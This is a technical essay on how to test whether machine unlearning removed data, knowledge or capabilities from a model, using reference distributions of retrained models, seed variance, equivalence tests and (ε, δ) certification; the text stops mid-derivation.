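# Testing whether a model no longer contains something when retraining is random

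## What is claimed, and what it is compared with

Machine unlearning is a field of research that tries to remove a body of knowledge, an ability, or the effect of certain data from a trained model. It began with privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and many researchers think this right extends to models trained on the data, though that is disputed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces how the purpose then widened to include copyright complaints and dangerous knowledge. A developer who announces such a removal makes a factual claim about a model, and other people need a way to check it.

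A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights, runs batches of examples through the network, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. By the end, each example has had a small effect on many weights, mixed with the effects of all the others. Deleting a row from a database is easy because the row is stored in one place, but no single part of a model corresponds to a training example. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can instead remove the examples from the training data and train a new model.

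Let D be the full training data. The examples whose influence the developer wants to remove form the forget set, D_f, and the remaining examples form the retain set, D_r. Training on all of D gives the original model. Training afresh on D_r alone gives a retrained model. Retraining a large model is often too expensive, so developers look for a cheaper procedure that alters the original model's weights. The result is called an unlearned model, whether or not the procedure worked. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition built on this set-up. The original model estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people were imagined to have asked for their data to be deleted. The 1,121 teams competed to write unlearning procedures that ran in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

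### The standard is a distribution

Many papers call retraining the "gold standard" for judging an unlearned model, but retraining can produce many different models. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and a number called the training seed fixes both. With another seed, the same recipe on the same data gives different weights. If A is the training procedure and D_r is the retained data, one retrained model is A(D_r; seed). The standard is the reference distribution, which is the distribution of A(D_r; seed) as the seed varies. It includes every model that retraining could have produced, each with its probability. *Machine Unlearning*, a set of lecture slides by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, gives two reasons why no single model can serve as the standard. Training is random, and the error surface of a neural network is non-convex, meaning that it can have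 many low points. Different runs therefore settle in different low points, and how far apart they end up has to be measured.

Unlearning procedures are usually random too, and have their own unlearning seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) sets out an evaluation that trains several original models with different training seeds, runs the unlearning procedure several times from each with different unlearning seeds, and averages over all the runs. Studies commonly use three, five or ten unlearning seeds. If all of those runs start from one original model, their spread shows how much the procedure varies on that model, but doesn't show what would have happened to another original model.

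A also has to stand for the entire training recipe, because a model depends on more than its data and seed. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), a sensitive statistical test distinguished retrained models from other models trained from scratch on the same retain set, but with a different batch size or half as many training steps. None of these models had trained on the forget set, so a detectable difference from the reference does not prove that forgotten data remain.

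The order of training also matters. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four orders, changing only the position of the safety data. They then used identical procedures to unlearn the safety data. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied by over 20% between orders, and forgetting was generally slowest when the safety data had come last. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the predictions of two models trained in different orders diverge exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so eventually both cannot match the same retrained model. The theorem covers only procedures that use the forget set alone, and does not establish how far access to the retain set could correct the divergence.

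### Three different claims

"We removed it" can mean that particular training examples no longer influence the model (the data claim), that the model no longer has a certain piece of knowledge (the knowledge claim), or that it no longer has a certain capability (the capability claim).

The data claim has the clearest reference, the distribution of A(D_r; seed). In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this goal "untraining", since it reverses training on one finite set of examples. They reserve "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of removing a whole concept or behaviour from some examples of it. Let S_full be every example in D that carries the concept. The reference for unlearning is then the distribution of A(D ∖ S_full; seed), which in practice matches the untraining reference only if the forget set already contains all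 of S_full.

They illustrate the gap with a training set of shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star. The retain set still has many circles but few stars, so a model retrained without the forget set classifies the two circles correctly and gets the star wrong. A model trained without any circles or stars gets all three wrong. The first model is the right comparison for a claim that the forget set's examples were removed, and the second for a claim that the concepts of circle and star were removed.

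Tests do not carry over from one claim to another. Membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data, suits a data claim. But even if the guesses fail on every example in the forget set, the model may still have all it learned about the subject from other examples, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, so the failure is weak evidence for a knowledge claim.

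It is harder to choose a reference model when the thing to be removed is a capability. If a developer could list every document that teaches a skill, retraining without those documents would be a meaningful comparison. For something as general as edge detection in an image model, Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no natural list, and they leave such cases outside their definition. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar range, from information present in the training data, such as a phone number, through information that a model can derive from patterns in the data, to "higher-order concepts" such as "Spiderman" or mathematical reasoning. A developer can delete a phone number from a dataset, but removing Spiderman requires deciding what to do with photographs of people in Halloween costumes.

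Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that someone has to decide what a goal such as forgetting how to make bombs covers. It might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. They call such goals policy-defined and would judge them against the policy, under names such as suppression, editing or alignment. They reserve "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call that same goal untraining, so the two position papers use "unlearning" for different goals. Both groups agree that a claim needs a stated reference, which is the part that matters for evidence.

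A claim that a model no longer contains certain data can have consequences for its capabilities. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that became better at mathematics in general by training, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. If models retrained without that material are worse at mathematics, a properly unlearned model must be worse too. If the retrained models are just as good, the unlearned model can keep its ability. In either case, refusing to answer the original problems doesn't show that the model has unlearned the material.

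### Why a retrained model may still answer correctly

A model trained without an example can often handle it, because other examples teach the same thing. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score. The score is the probability, over training seeds, that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus the same probability for models trained without it. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because hardly any model would predict "chair" without training on that picture. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero. If a forget set contains only ordinary pictures with little influence, the unchanged original model comes close to satisfying the data claim.

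A language model retrained without a passage can still reproduce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model completed exactly when given the first half. They deleted exact matches of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. For every such passage the researchers looked up, the training data still held near-duplicates. A much stricter filter, which deleted text sharing as few as five consecutive tokens with the passages, reduced the share to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, but it also removed about 31% of the training data. *Train Once,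 Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match experiment on OLMo-2-1B, an open language model, with 1,000 memorised passages, and the model trained without them still completed a significant fraction.

The 40% figure reflects how the researchers chose the forget set as much as how language models generalise. The forget set lists only exact strings, so near-copies stay in the retain set, where they are legitimate training data under the data claim. A publisher who wanted the text gone would call the result a failure, but would be making a different claim.

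### Ten retrained models: an invented example

In this invented example, a developer trains ten models on the retain set, each with its own seed, and tests them on twenty-option multiple-choice questions about the forget set. The retrained models score 61, 62, 63, 63, 64, 64, 65, 65, 66 and 67%. The original model scores 99%. One unlearning procedure produces a model that scores 64%, and another produces one that scores 5%.

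The 5% score is weaker evidence than the 64% that the data's influence is gone, although it looks like more thorough removal. Training without the forget set leads to a score of about 64%, because the retain set covers much of the same material. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the original model is nineteen standard deviations above their mean and the 5% model is thirty-two below it. Retraining does not produce scores this far from the mean. The second procedure has pushed the model away from the right answers, and an outsider could use the unusual failures to work out what was in the forget set.

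A score of 64% does not prove that the influence has gone, either. The original model answers 99 of every hundred questions correctly, and a filter on its output that made 35 of those answers wrong would lower its score to 64% without changing its weights. Ten models also give only a rough picture of the reference distribution. If an unlearned model came from that distribution, its score would be equally likely to take any of eleven places in a ranking with the other ten (ignoring ties), so it would fall outside their range with probability 2/11, or 18%. A score of 68% would therefore be no reason for concern.

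Now suppose that the questions test a skill the developer has promised to remove completely. Guessing among twenty options gives 5%, and models trained without any material on the skill might well score about the same. The model that scores 64% fails this test, and so do the ten retrained models, because they learned the skill from the retain set. The model that scores 5% meets the capability claim, but the skill may be hidden rather than absent, and a little further training may bring it back.

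### What counts as support

The same rule of evidence applies to all three claims. A result supports removal only to the extent that it is more likely if the material is gone than if it remains. The ratio P(result | gone) / P(result | remains) measures this. A value well above 1 supports the claim, a value below 1 counts against it, and a value of 1 means the result provides no evidence either way, however good it looks.

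In the invented example, a score between 61 and 67% has a probability of about 9/11, or 82%, if the unlearned model comes from the reference distribution. The ratio divides this by the probability that a failed procedure scores in the same range, which depends on how procedures fail. If the scores of failed procedures were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 99, 7% of them would fall in that range, and the ratio would be about 12. If the developer had adjusted the procedure until its score matched those of the retrained models, a failed procedure would almost always score in that range, and a score of 64% would be no evidence that the procedure had worked.

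Under the same rule, a weak attack is poor evidence because an attack that would fail whether or not the data remained has a ratio of 1. The competition's organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, make this point about attackers who try to tell unlearned models from retrained ones, so for each example in the forget set the organisers tried many decision rules and counted only the most successful.

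Published studies more often report a significance test. The tester assumes a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very improbable were it true. A common null hypothesis here is that unlearned and retrained models do not differ. Rejecting it shows a difference, but failing to reject it shows only that the test did not find one. How informative that is depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when one exists. Suppose the developer in the example makes ten unlearned models with the same spread as the ten retrained ones. If the true gap between the averages is three points, a standard t-test at the 5% level detects it about 93% of the time. If the gap is one point, the test detects it about 21% of the time, so about four developers in five would report "no significant difference" despite the gap. With fewer models, the test would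 miss it more often.

Changing the null hypothesis does not necessarily solve this problem. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* proposes the null hypothesis that unlearning was effective, meaning that unlearned models are close to retrained ones relative to their distance from the original models. This prevents trivial differences in training settings from causing a procedure to fail the test, but anyone who doubts that unlearning worked must still provide the evidence against it.

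An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The tester names a margin in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large. The usual form, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests separately whether the difference could lie above the upper limit and whether it could lie below the lower one. The tester concludes that the models are equivalent only after rejecting both possibilities. With too few models, the developer cannot show equivalence. The conclusion also depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 40 points, the original model's 99% would count as equivalent to 64%.

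Failing an equivalence test does not prove that two models differ. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearned language models with baseline models on the retain set, using a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not establish equivalence on any measure. For the similarity of English plots, the average fell from 0.98 to 0.79, a difference well outside the margin. For narrative voice in Dutch, the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, a difference well within the margin, but the test still failed. The paper describes equivalence as "rejected" on every measure, but for the Dutch result the test only failed to show it.

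Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used TOST to test whether it matters which weights an unlearning procedure changes. They set the margin at 5 percentage points, slightly above the 3 to 4 points by which results varied between seeds. This is a reasonable convention, but averaging over more seeds can reveal differences smaller than the noise of one run, so the margin should depend mainly on what size of difference matters. They measured how often someone with five pictures of the forgotten class could recognise others from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, three variants of the procedure gave 93.2, 93.9 and 93.6%, which were equivalent under the test. All three were far above retraining, which gave 41.5%, even though none of them ever gave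 the forgotten class as its output.

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, the same three variants were neither significantly different from the retrained model nor equivalent to it. Results varied so much from class to class that Habbati and colleagues calculated they would need about 40 classes, and they had tested ten. One variant matched the retrained model's average of 25.5% exactly, but the researchers did not count this as successful unlearning. An untrained network scored 22.4%, so the measure had almost no room to show that anything remained.

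## How much retrained models differ from one another

The ten retrained models in the invented example scored between 61 and 67%. The spread among real retrained models depends on what the tester measures. Image classifiers trained with different seeds often have average accuracies within a fraction of a percentage point of each other, yet classify many individual pictures differently. Small language models trained on the same text can differ in whether they have a skill. A tester needs to know how much retrained models differ from one another to interpret an unlearned model's distance from them.

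### Where the randomness comes from

The training seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, which also determines which examples share a batch. It also fixes the random choices in augmentation and dropout, when these are used. Many image recipes use augmentation, which randomly alters each picture every time it is used, for instance by flipping it or blanking out a patch. Some also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

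Fixing the random seed does not necessarily make the hardware's arithmetic repeatable. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order their parallel calculations finish. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues fixed all their software seeds but did not force the processor to calculate weight updates in a fixed order, so training twice with the same seed could have given them two different models.

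Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reviews two studies in which the starting weights mattered more than the data order and one in which the opposite was true. In a fourth study, models whose starting weights differed by a single bit ended up disagreeing as much as if everything random had changed. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed this, though the result depended on how long training lasted. If one bit is enough, fixing the data order or the starting weights will not make the reference distribution much narrower.

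### How a small difference grows

Each training step calculates its update from the current weights. If two runs differ slightly after one step, their next updates also differ, and the runs can drift towards different low points of the error surface. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this process in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, changed one slightly, and finished training both with identical batches, augmentation and arithmetic, so that any difference at the end came from that one change.

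The researchers measured the difference using the loss barrier, which is the rise in error along the straight line between the two finished models' weights. On CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect if the researchers made them 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only a change about a tenth the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier.

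Two networks can also look different because they have the same hidden units in a different order. When Kwok and colleagues reordered the units to match, the barriers did not shrink. This suggests that the runs had learned different functions, although a better matching method might still find an alignment. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in step size at the start made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity. Neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially, despite the paper's title.

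### Average accuracy and single examples

Retrained models can differ from one another and still be nearly equal in accuracy. Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed, with 64 passes over the data in each run. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Results on individual pictures varied far more. For example, 36.2% of the networks labeled one test picture correctly, and 60.7% labeled another correctly.

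The errors on these two pictures were almost unrelated. If they were fully independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would label both correctly, and the actual share was 21.83%. Average accuracy is therefore steady for the same reason that the share of heads in thousands of coin tosses is steady. Let p_i be the proportion of retrained models that are right about example i. With independent errors, the variance of accuracy over n examples is

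(1/n²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i).

For the 10,000 test pictures this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

Forget sets are usually much smaller than test sets. For 100 pictures of the same kind, the formula gives a standard deviation ten times as large, about 1.5 points. For the single picture with p = 0.607, it gives 49 points, so an unlearned model's answer on that picture is almost no evidence of whether the model has forgotten it.

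Jordan also found a way to estimate the spread without training many models. It applies to tasks with two classes and assumes that the networks are calibrated as a group. For example, of the pictures that 30% of the networks label "cat", about 30% are cats. If the networks also have nearly equal true accuracy, the variance is roughly the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With a 5% error rate and 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points. The formula closely matched the observed spread on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

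Most of the variation in test accuracy between runs comes from the limited number of test pictures. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between runs. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) also reports, from 10,000 runs at each of several settings, that the variance in this underlying accuracy was at most a fifth of the variance on the test set.

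Retrained models differ more in accuracy on data unlike their training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimated standard deviation of their underlying accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. A forget set can be unlike the retain set, for example if it holds every picture from one hospital. Retrained models may then differ more on the forget set than on ordinary test data.

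Language models also differ more in details than in averages. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their averages over a set of language tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, had a spread of 1.6 points. The paper's extra training stage appeared to lower the BLiMP score by 0.3 points with one seed and raise it by 0.9 with another.

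Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, larger models became more alike, but smaller ones did not. The models agreed less on rare tokens than on common ones, and less on content words such as nouns than on function words such as "the". Forget sets for language models often consist of unusual names and facts, so agreement measured on ordinary text probably overstates how closely retrained models agree on the forget set.

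### Skills that only some runs learn

Retrained models differ most in their capabilities. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) describes fifty pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Most of the runs developed in very similar ways, though there were a few outliers. But models that develop similarly overall can still differ in a particular skill.

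Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also studied ten seeds at each of five sizes in this range. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat and had to supply the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The models that learned the skill did so abruptly and at different times.

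The jump came when the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, learned to find the earlier copy of the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the skill, so the earlier model lacked little else.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs can fall into two clusters. They trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. At many model sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between.

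Zhao and colleagues then replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model, with random weights and trained it further on news articles mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Over 80 runs, the scores formed two clusters. One was near 0%, because the models did not answer in the required format. The other was at 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, or somewhat higher. With the same data, all 80 runs of a model three times as large reached at least about the guessing level. These runs kept most of the pretrained weights, and the clusters differed mainly in whether the models followed the answer format, so they are only indirect evidence about how full retraining would affect knowledge.

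Comparing an unlearned model with the average retrained model can mislead when the retrained models' scores form clusters. If half of them score 0% and half score 30%, the average is 15%, a score that no retrained model has. The individual scores are therefore more useful than their mean. Small samples can also miss a cluster. Suppose that one retrained model in five acquires a skill. Three retrained models would all lack it 51% of the time, and ten would all lack it 11% of the time. A tester could then treat the skill as proof that the unlearned model retains data it was meant to forget, even though retraining without those data sometimes produces the same skill.

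### How the training seed affects unlearning

The result of an unlearning procedure can depend on which original model it starts from. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 procedures, starting each from original models trained with ten different seeds. Lanyon and colleagues used 75 training seeds and ran each procedure with ten unlearning seeds from every original model, giving 750 unlearned models per procedure and forget set.

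The researchers' original models were ResNet-18s, image networks with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-20, the same pictures sorted into 20 broad classes. In some experiments the forget set was a whole class. In others it was one fine class within a broad class, such as one type of tree, so the retain set still contained pictures with the same label. They measured accuracy on test pictures of the forgotten class (forget accuracy) and on test pictures of the others (retain accuracy).

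The following calculation shows how many seeds of each kind a reliable average needs. Let Z_ij be the score of the j-th unlearned model made from the i-th original model, and write it as

Z_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij.

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is the effect of the training seed, with variance σ²_train, and b_ij is the effect of the unlearning seed, with average variance σ²_unlearn. With I original models and J unlearning runs from each, the average score is

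μ + (1/I) Σ a_i + (1/IJ) Σ b_ij.

The seeds are independent, so the variances add. Averaging I independent effects divides their variance by I, and averaging IJ of them divides it by IJ. The variance of the average score is therefore

var = σ²_train/I + σ²_unlearn/(IJ) = (1/I)(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J).

More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. However large J is, a study with one original model is left with all of σ²_train.

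UNSIR is a procedure that damages a model's knowledge of a class by training it on artificial noise, then repairs the rest with retained data. When it removed whole classes, the variances of forget accuracy were 38.6 for the training seed and 22.9 for the unlearning seed, in squared percentage points. The formula then gives:

| Original models (I) | Unlearning runs from each (J) | Standard deviation of the average |
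|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 100 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 points |

The first and third rows use the same number of unlearned models, but spreading them over ten original models cuts the standard deviation by more than half. Lanyon and colleagues calculated that a 95% confidence interval two points wide would need, on average, 184 original models with three unlearning runs from each. The variances are averages over ten combinations of dataset and forgotten class. They differed greatly between combinations, so some classes would need far fewer models.

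Variation between training seeds is easiest to miss when the unlearning procedure is deterministic. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, and a corrected version of its code makes no random choices. Ten runs from one original model therefore give identical results, but across original models trained with different seeds, forget accuracy had a variance of 455, or a standard deviation of 21 points. Lanyon and colleagues kept the settings chosen for the uncorrected code, and new settings might reduce this spread.

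The training seed was not always the main source of variance. One procedure, Random Labels, trains the model on forget-set pictures with wrong labels. Forget accuracy barely varied when it removed a whole class, but when it removed a fine class, the unlearning seed contributed a variance of 43.4 and the training seed only 7.2. Even so, for a fixed number of unlearned models, using more original models never increases the variance of the average, though original models usually take much more compute to make.

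Lanyon and colleagues also fine-tuned five copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and applied several unlearning procedures. With some procedures, the forgetting scores covered nearly the whole scale. But each score was a p-value from a test against a retrained model, and p-values vary widely between 0 and 1 even when there is no difference to find, so their spread is weaker evidence than the spread in forget accuracy.

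In the image experiments, retrained models usually varied less than unlearned ones. This is partly unavoidable when the forget set is a whole class, because a retrained network never learns to use the missing label, and its forget accuracy should be zero whatever the seed. But unlearning can also turn original models with similar accuracy into unlearned models with very different accuracy, so the spread of unlearned models is a poor estimate of the spread of the reference distribution. A procedure can match the retrained models on average even when most of its individual results are too high or too low.

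A result averaged over 75 original models supports a claim about an unlearning procedure. A claim about a released model concerns one original model and the one unlearned model made from it, so a tester checking that claim learns more from extra retrained models than from extra original ones.

### Starting from a fixed checkpoint

Developers often start from a pretrained checkpoint, a saved model already trained on other data. Retraining can then mean repeating only the later training from that checkpoint, without the forget set. All models retrained this way have the same starting weights, which removes one source of randomness.

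An experiment's setup can remove all randomness from retraining. In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) tested an unlearning procedure on image networks with three seeds. They kept the data order and augmentation the same throughout, so the seed controlled only the starting weights. For networks that began from a pretrained checkpoint, those weights were fixed too, so retraining was deterministic and all three seeds shared one retrained model. The reference distribution for these networks is a single point, but only because the researchers chose one data order out of many.

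Tang and colleagues also retrained twice more with other data orders. For each pair of retrained models, they measured the distance between the two weight changes from training and divided it by the size of one of them. The ratio was 0.72 to 0.73 for models that shared the checkpoint, and 1.5 to 1.7 for models trained from scratch. Two unrelated changes of equal size would give about 1.4, the square root of 2. Sharing the checkpoint thus made the retrained models much more alike, but changing the data order still separated them by nearly three quarters of how far training had moved their weights.

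Starting from a pretrained checkpoint does not always make training predictable. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones, but that longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. On two of five tasks, fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT differed most when they started from the longest-trained checkpoint. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of underlying accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The Qwen models that split into two clusters also shared most of their starting weights.

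Retraining from a fixed checkpoint also narrows the claim that the test can support. If the forget set's examples were already in the pretraining data, every model retrained from the checkpoint inherits their influence. An unlearned model that matches those retrained models may have lost what later training taught it about the examples but kept what the checkpoint had already learned from them.

### One retrained model or the whole distribution

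A tester can compare an unlearned model either with the model that the same seed would have produced without the forget set, or with the distribution of such models over all seeds.

The same-seed model shows what the forget set changed in this particular model, which someone whose photographs a company used might well want to know. The whole distribution of retrained models shows whether retraining could plausibly have produced a model like this one. That comparison suits a developer who could have met the request by retraining with any seed. Requiring a match to the same-seed model would be stricter than requiring retraining, because a model retrained with a different seed would fail.

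The same-seed model is also hard to define. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but their effect depends on the data. Suppose the original model trained on 50,000 pictures in batches of 500, so each pass took 100 steps. Removing 5,000 pictures leaves 90 steps per pass, and shuffling the remaining 45,000 with the same seed gives different batches from the first step. The developer could instead keep the old order and leave gaps, which makes most batches smaller, or fill the gaps with later pictures, which also changes the batches. Augmentation raises the same problem, because each picture uses the next random numbers and a missing picture shifts the numbers for every picture after it. The developer must also decide whether the step size should follow its old schedule by steps or by passes over the data.

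Each of these choices gives a different training run, and none is the only correct meaning of "the same seed". The choice probably matters when training from scratch, because experiments by Kwok and colleagues make it unlikely that all the runs would end in nearly the same place. In one experiment, a change that imitated a small extra step on another batch of data produced large barriers when made at the start of training, even at one ten-thousandth the size of the starting weights. They did not test removing data, but removing a tenth of the pictures changes the gradients from the first step.

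A same-seed comparison is useful when the two runs stay close together. Suppose the scores of original and retrained models each have standard deviation σ, and the scores of same-seed pairs have correlation ρ. The difference within a pair then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance that two different seeds would give, so a small effect of the forget set is easier to see. If ρ is near zero, sharing a seed gives almost no advantage.

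When a model is trained from scratch, a single changed bit can produce as much disagreement as a new seed, so the whole distribution of retrained models is probably a better reference than one same-seed model. Fine-tuning from a stable checkpoint can be less sensitive to small changes. A same-seed model is then informative if the developer states how the batches were rebuilt and also retrains with several other data orders to show how much the result depends on that choice.

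## What can be proved, and about what

When retraining is random, the strongest evidence of removal would be a proof that unlearning produces almost the same distribution of models as retraining. Researchers have such proofs for simple models and, with a large loss of accuracy, for neural networks. They state the result as (ε, δ)-unlearning. The idea comes from differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data.

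### A limit on telling two distributions apart

Let P be the distribution of unlearned models, over all the random choices in training and unlearning, and let Q be the reference distribution. A procedure gives (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

P(T) ≤ e^ε Q(T) + δ and Q(T) ≤ e^ε P(T) + δ.

The first inequality limits how much more likely unlearning is than retraining to produce a model in T. The second limits the reverse. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. ε bounds the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ allows a small excess over that bound. δ needs to be very small, because a procedure that worked perfectly except for publishing the forget set once in every 10,000 runs would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001.

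The hockey-stick divergence expresses the same condition as a single number in each direction:

E_γ(P‖Q) = max over T of [P(T) − γQ(T)] = ∫ max(0, p(w) − γq(w)) dw.

Here p and q are the densities of the two distributions at the weights w, and γ = e^ε. The worst set T contains exactly those weights at which p is greater than γq. E_γ is called the hockey-stick divergence because the graph of max(0, x − γ) is flat and then rises, like a hockey stick. The procedure gives (ε, δ)-unlearning if E_γ(P‖Q) and E_γ(Q‖P) are both at most δ.

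Suppose only three models are possible. Retraining produces them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and unlearning with probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The largest ratio between a model's two probabilities is 0.20/0.15, or 1.33, so the guarantee holds with ε = 0.29 and δ = 0. It also holds with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.034, because 0.20 − e^0.1 × 0.15 = 0.034. Since the same two distributions satisfy the guarantee for many combinations of ε and δ, reporting only one of the two numbers gives very little information.

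Suppose an observer examines one model and at first thinks it equally likely to be unlearned or retrained. If δ = 0, Bayes' rule limits the observer's certainty afterwards to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73.1% for ε = 1 and 95.3% for ε = 3. Similarly, a test that wrongly rejects 5% of retrained models can reject at most 5.5% of unlearned models at ε = 0.1, and at most 13.6% at ε = 1. This limit applies to every possible test on the model, because the models that a test rejects form one of the sets T.

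The observer in this definition sees only the finished model. Even after perfect retraining, someone who kept a copy of the original model could compare the two, and the changes might reveal what was in the forget set.

### What counts as the reference

The definition leaves open how to produce Q, and the papers that introduced it made different choices. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) started from an email in which the UK Biobank, a store of medical and genetic records, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. Their definition requires the unlearned model to have exactly the same distribution as a model retrained without the deleted example. They also suggested an approximate version that uses only the first of the two inequalities, with δ = 0. A procedure that could produce models from only half of the reference distribution might pass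 this version with ε = 0.69, because no model would be more than twice as likely as under retraining.

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) used both inequalities and kept plain retraining as the reference. This requires training to be random, because if retraining always gave the same weights, a procedure that missed them by even the smallest amount could be told apart from retraining with certainty.

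*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) uses a different reference, a model retrained without the forget set and then run through the unlearning procedure with nothing to delete. Training can then be deterministic, because the unlearning procedure adds the same noise to both models. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) covers both choices with a definition that accepts as a reference any algorithm that has no access to the forget set.

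The choice of reference affects what a certificate guarantees. A procedure that ignores its input and sets every weight to zero would satisfy the definition of Sekhari and colleagues perfectly, because it would do the same to a retrained model. In the earlier invented example, a procedure that reduced every model to guessing would produce a model that scored 5%, whether it started from the original model or a retrained one. It would earn a perfect certificate, even though the ten retrained models scored 61 to 67%. The certificate would correctly establish that nothing of the forget set remained, but the developer would still have to show separately that the model performed well.

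Some models need no approximation. If a model is the average of n numbers, the developer can subtract the m deleted numbers from the total and divide by n − m, as Sekhari and colleagues note. This gives exactly the result of retraining, so ε and δ are both zero. A model trained with strong enough differential privacy needs no unlearning, because no small group of examples had much influence on it. But Guo and colleagues point out that most such models lose a lot of accuracy.

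### Certified removal, step by step

Guo and colleagues worked between these extremes, with linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Training minimises

L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(wᵀx_i, y_i) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓ is the error on one example and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The function is convex and has a single lowest point w*, so there is only one place for retraining to go.

Suppose someone asks the developer to remove the last example, leaving the data D′. At w* the gradient of the full function is zero. Without the last example's contribution, the gradient at w* becomes −Δ, where Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*ᵀx_n, y_n). The developer then takes one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the function to estimate where the new lowest point is:

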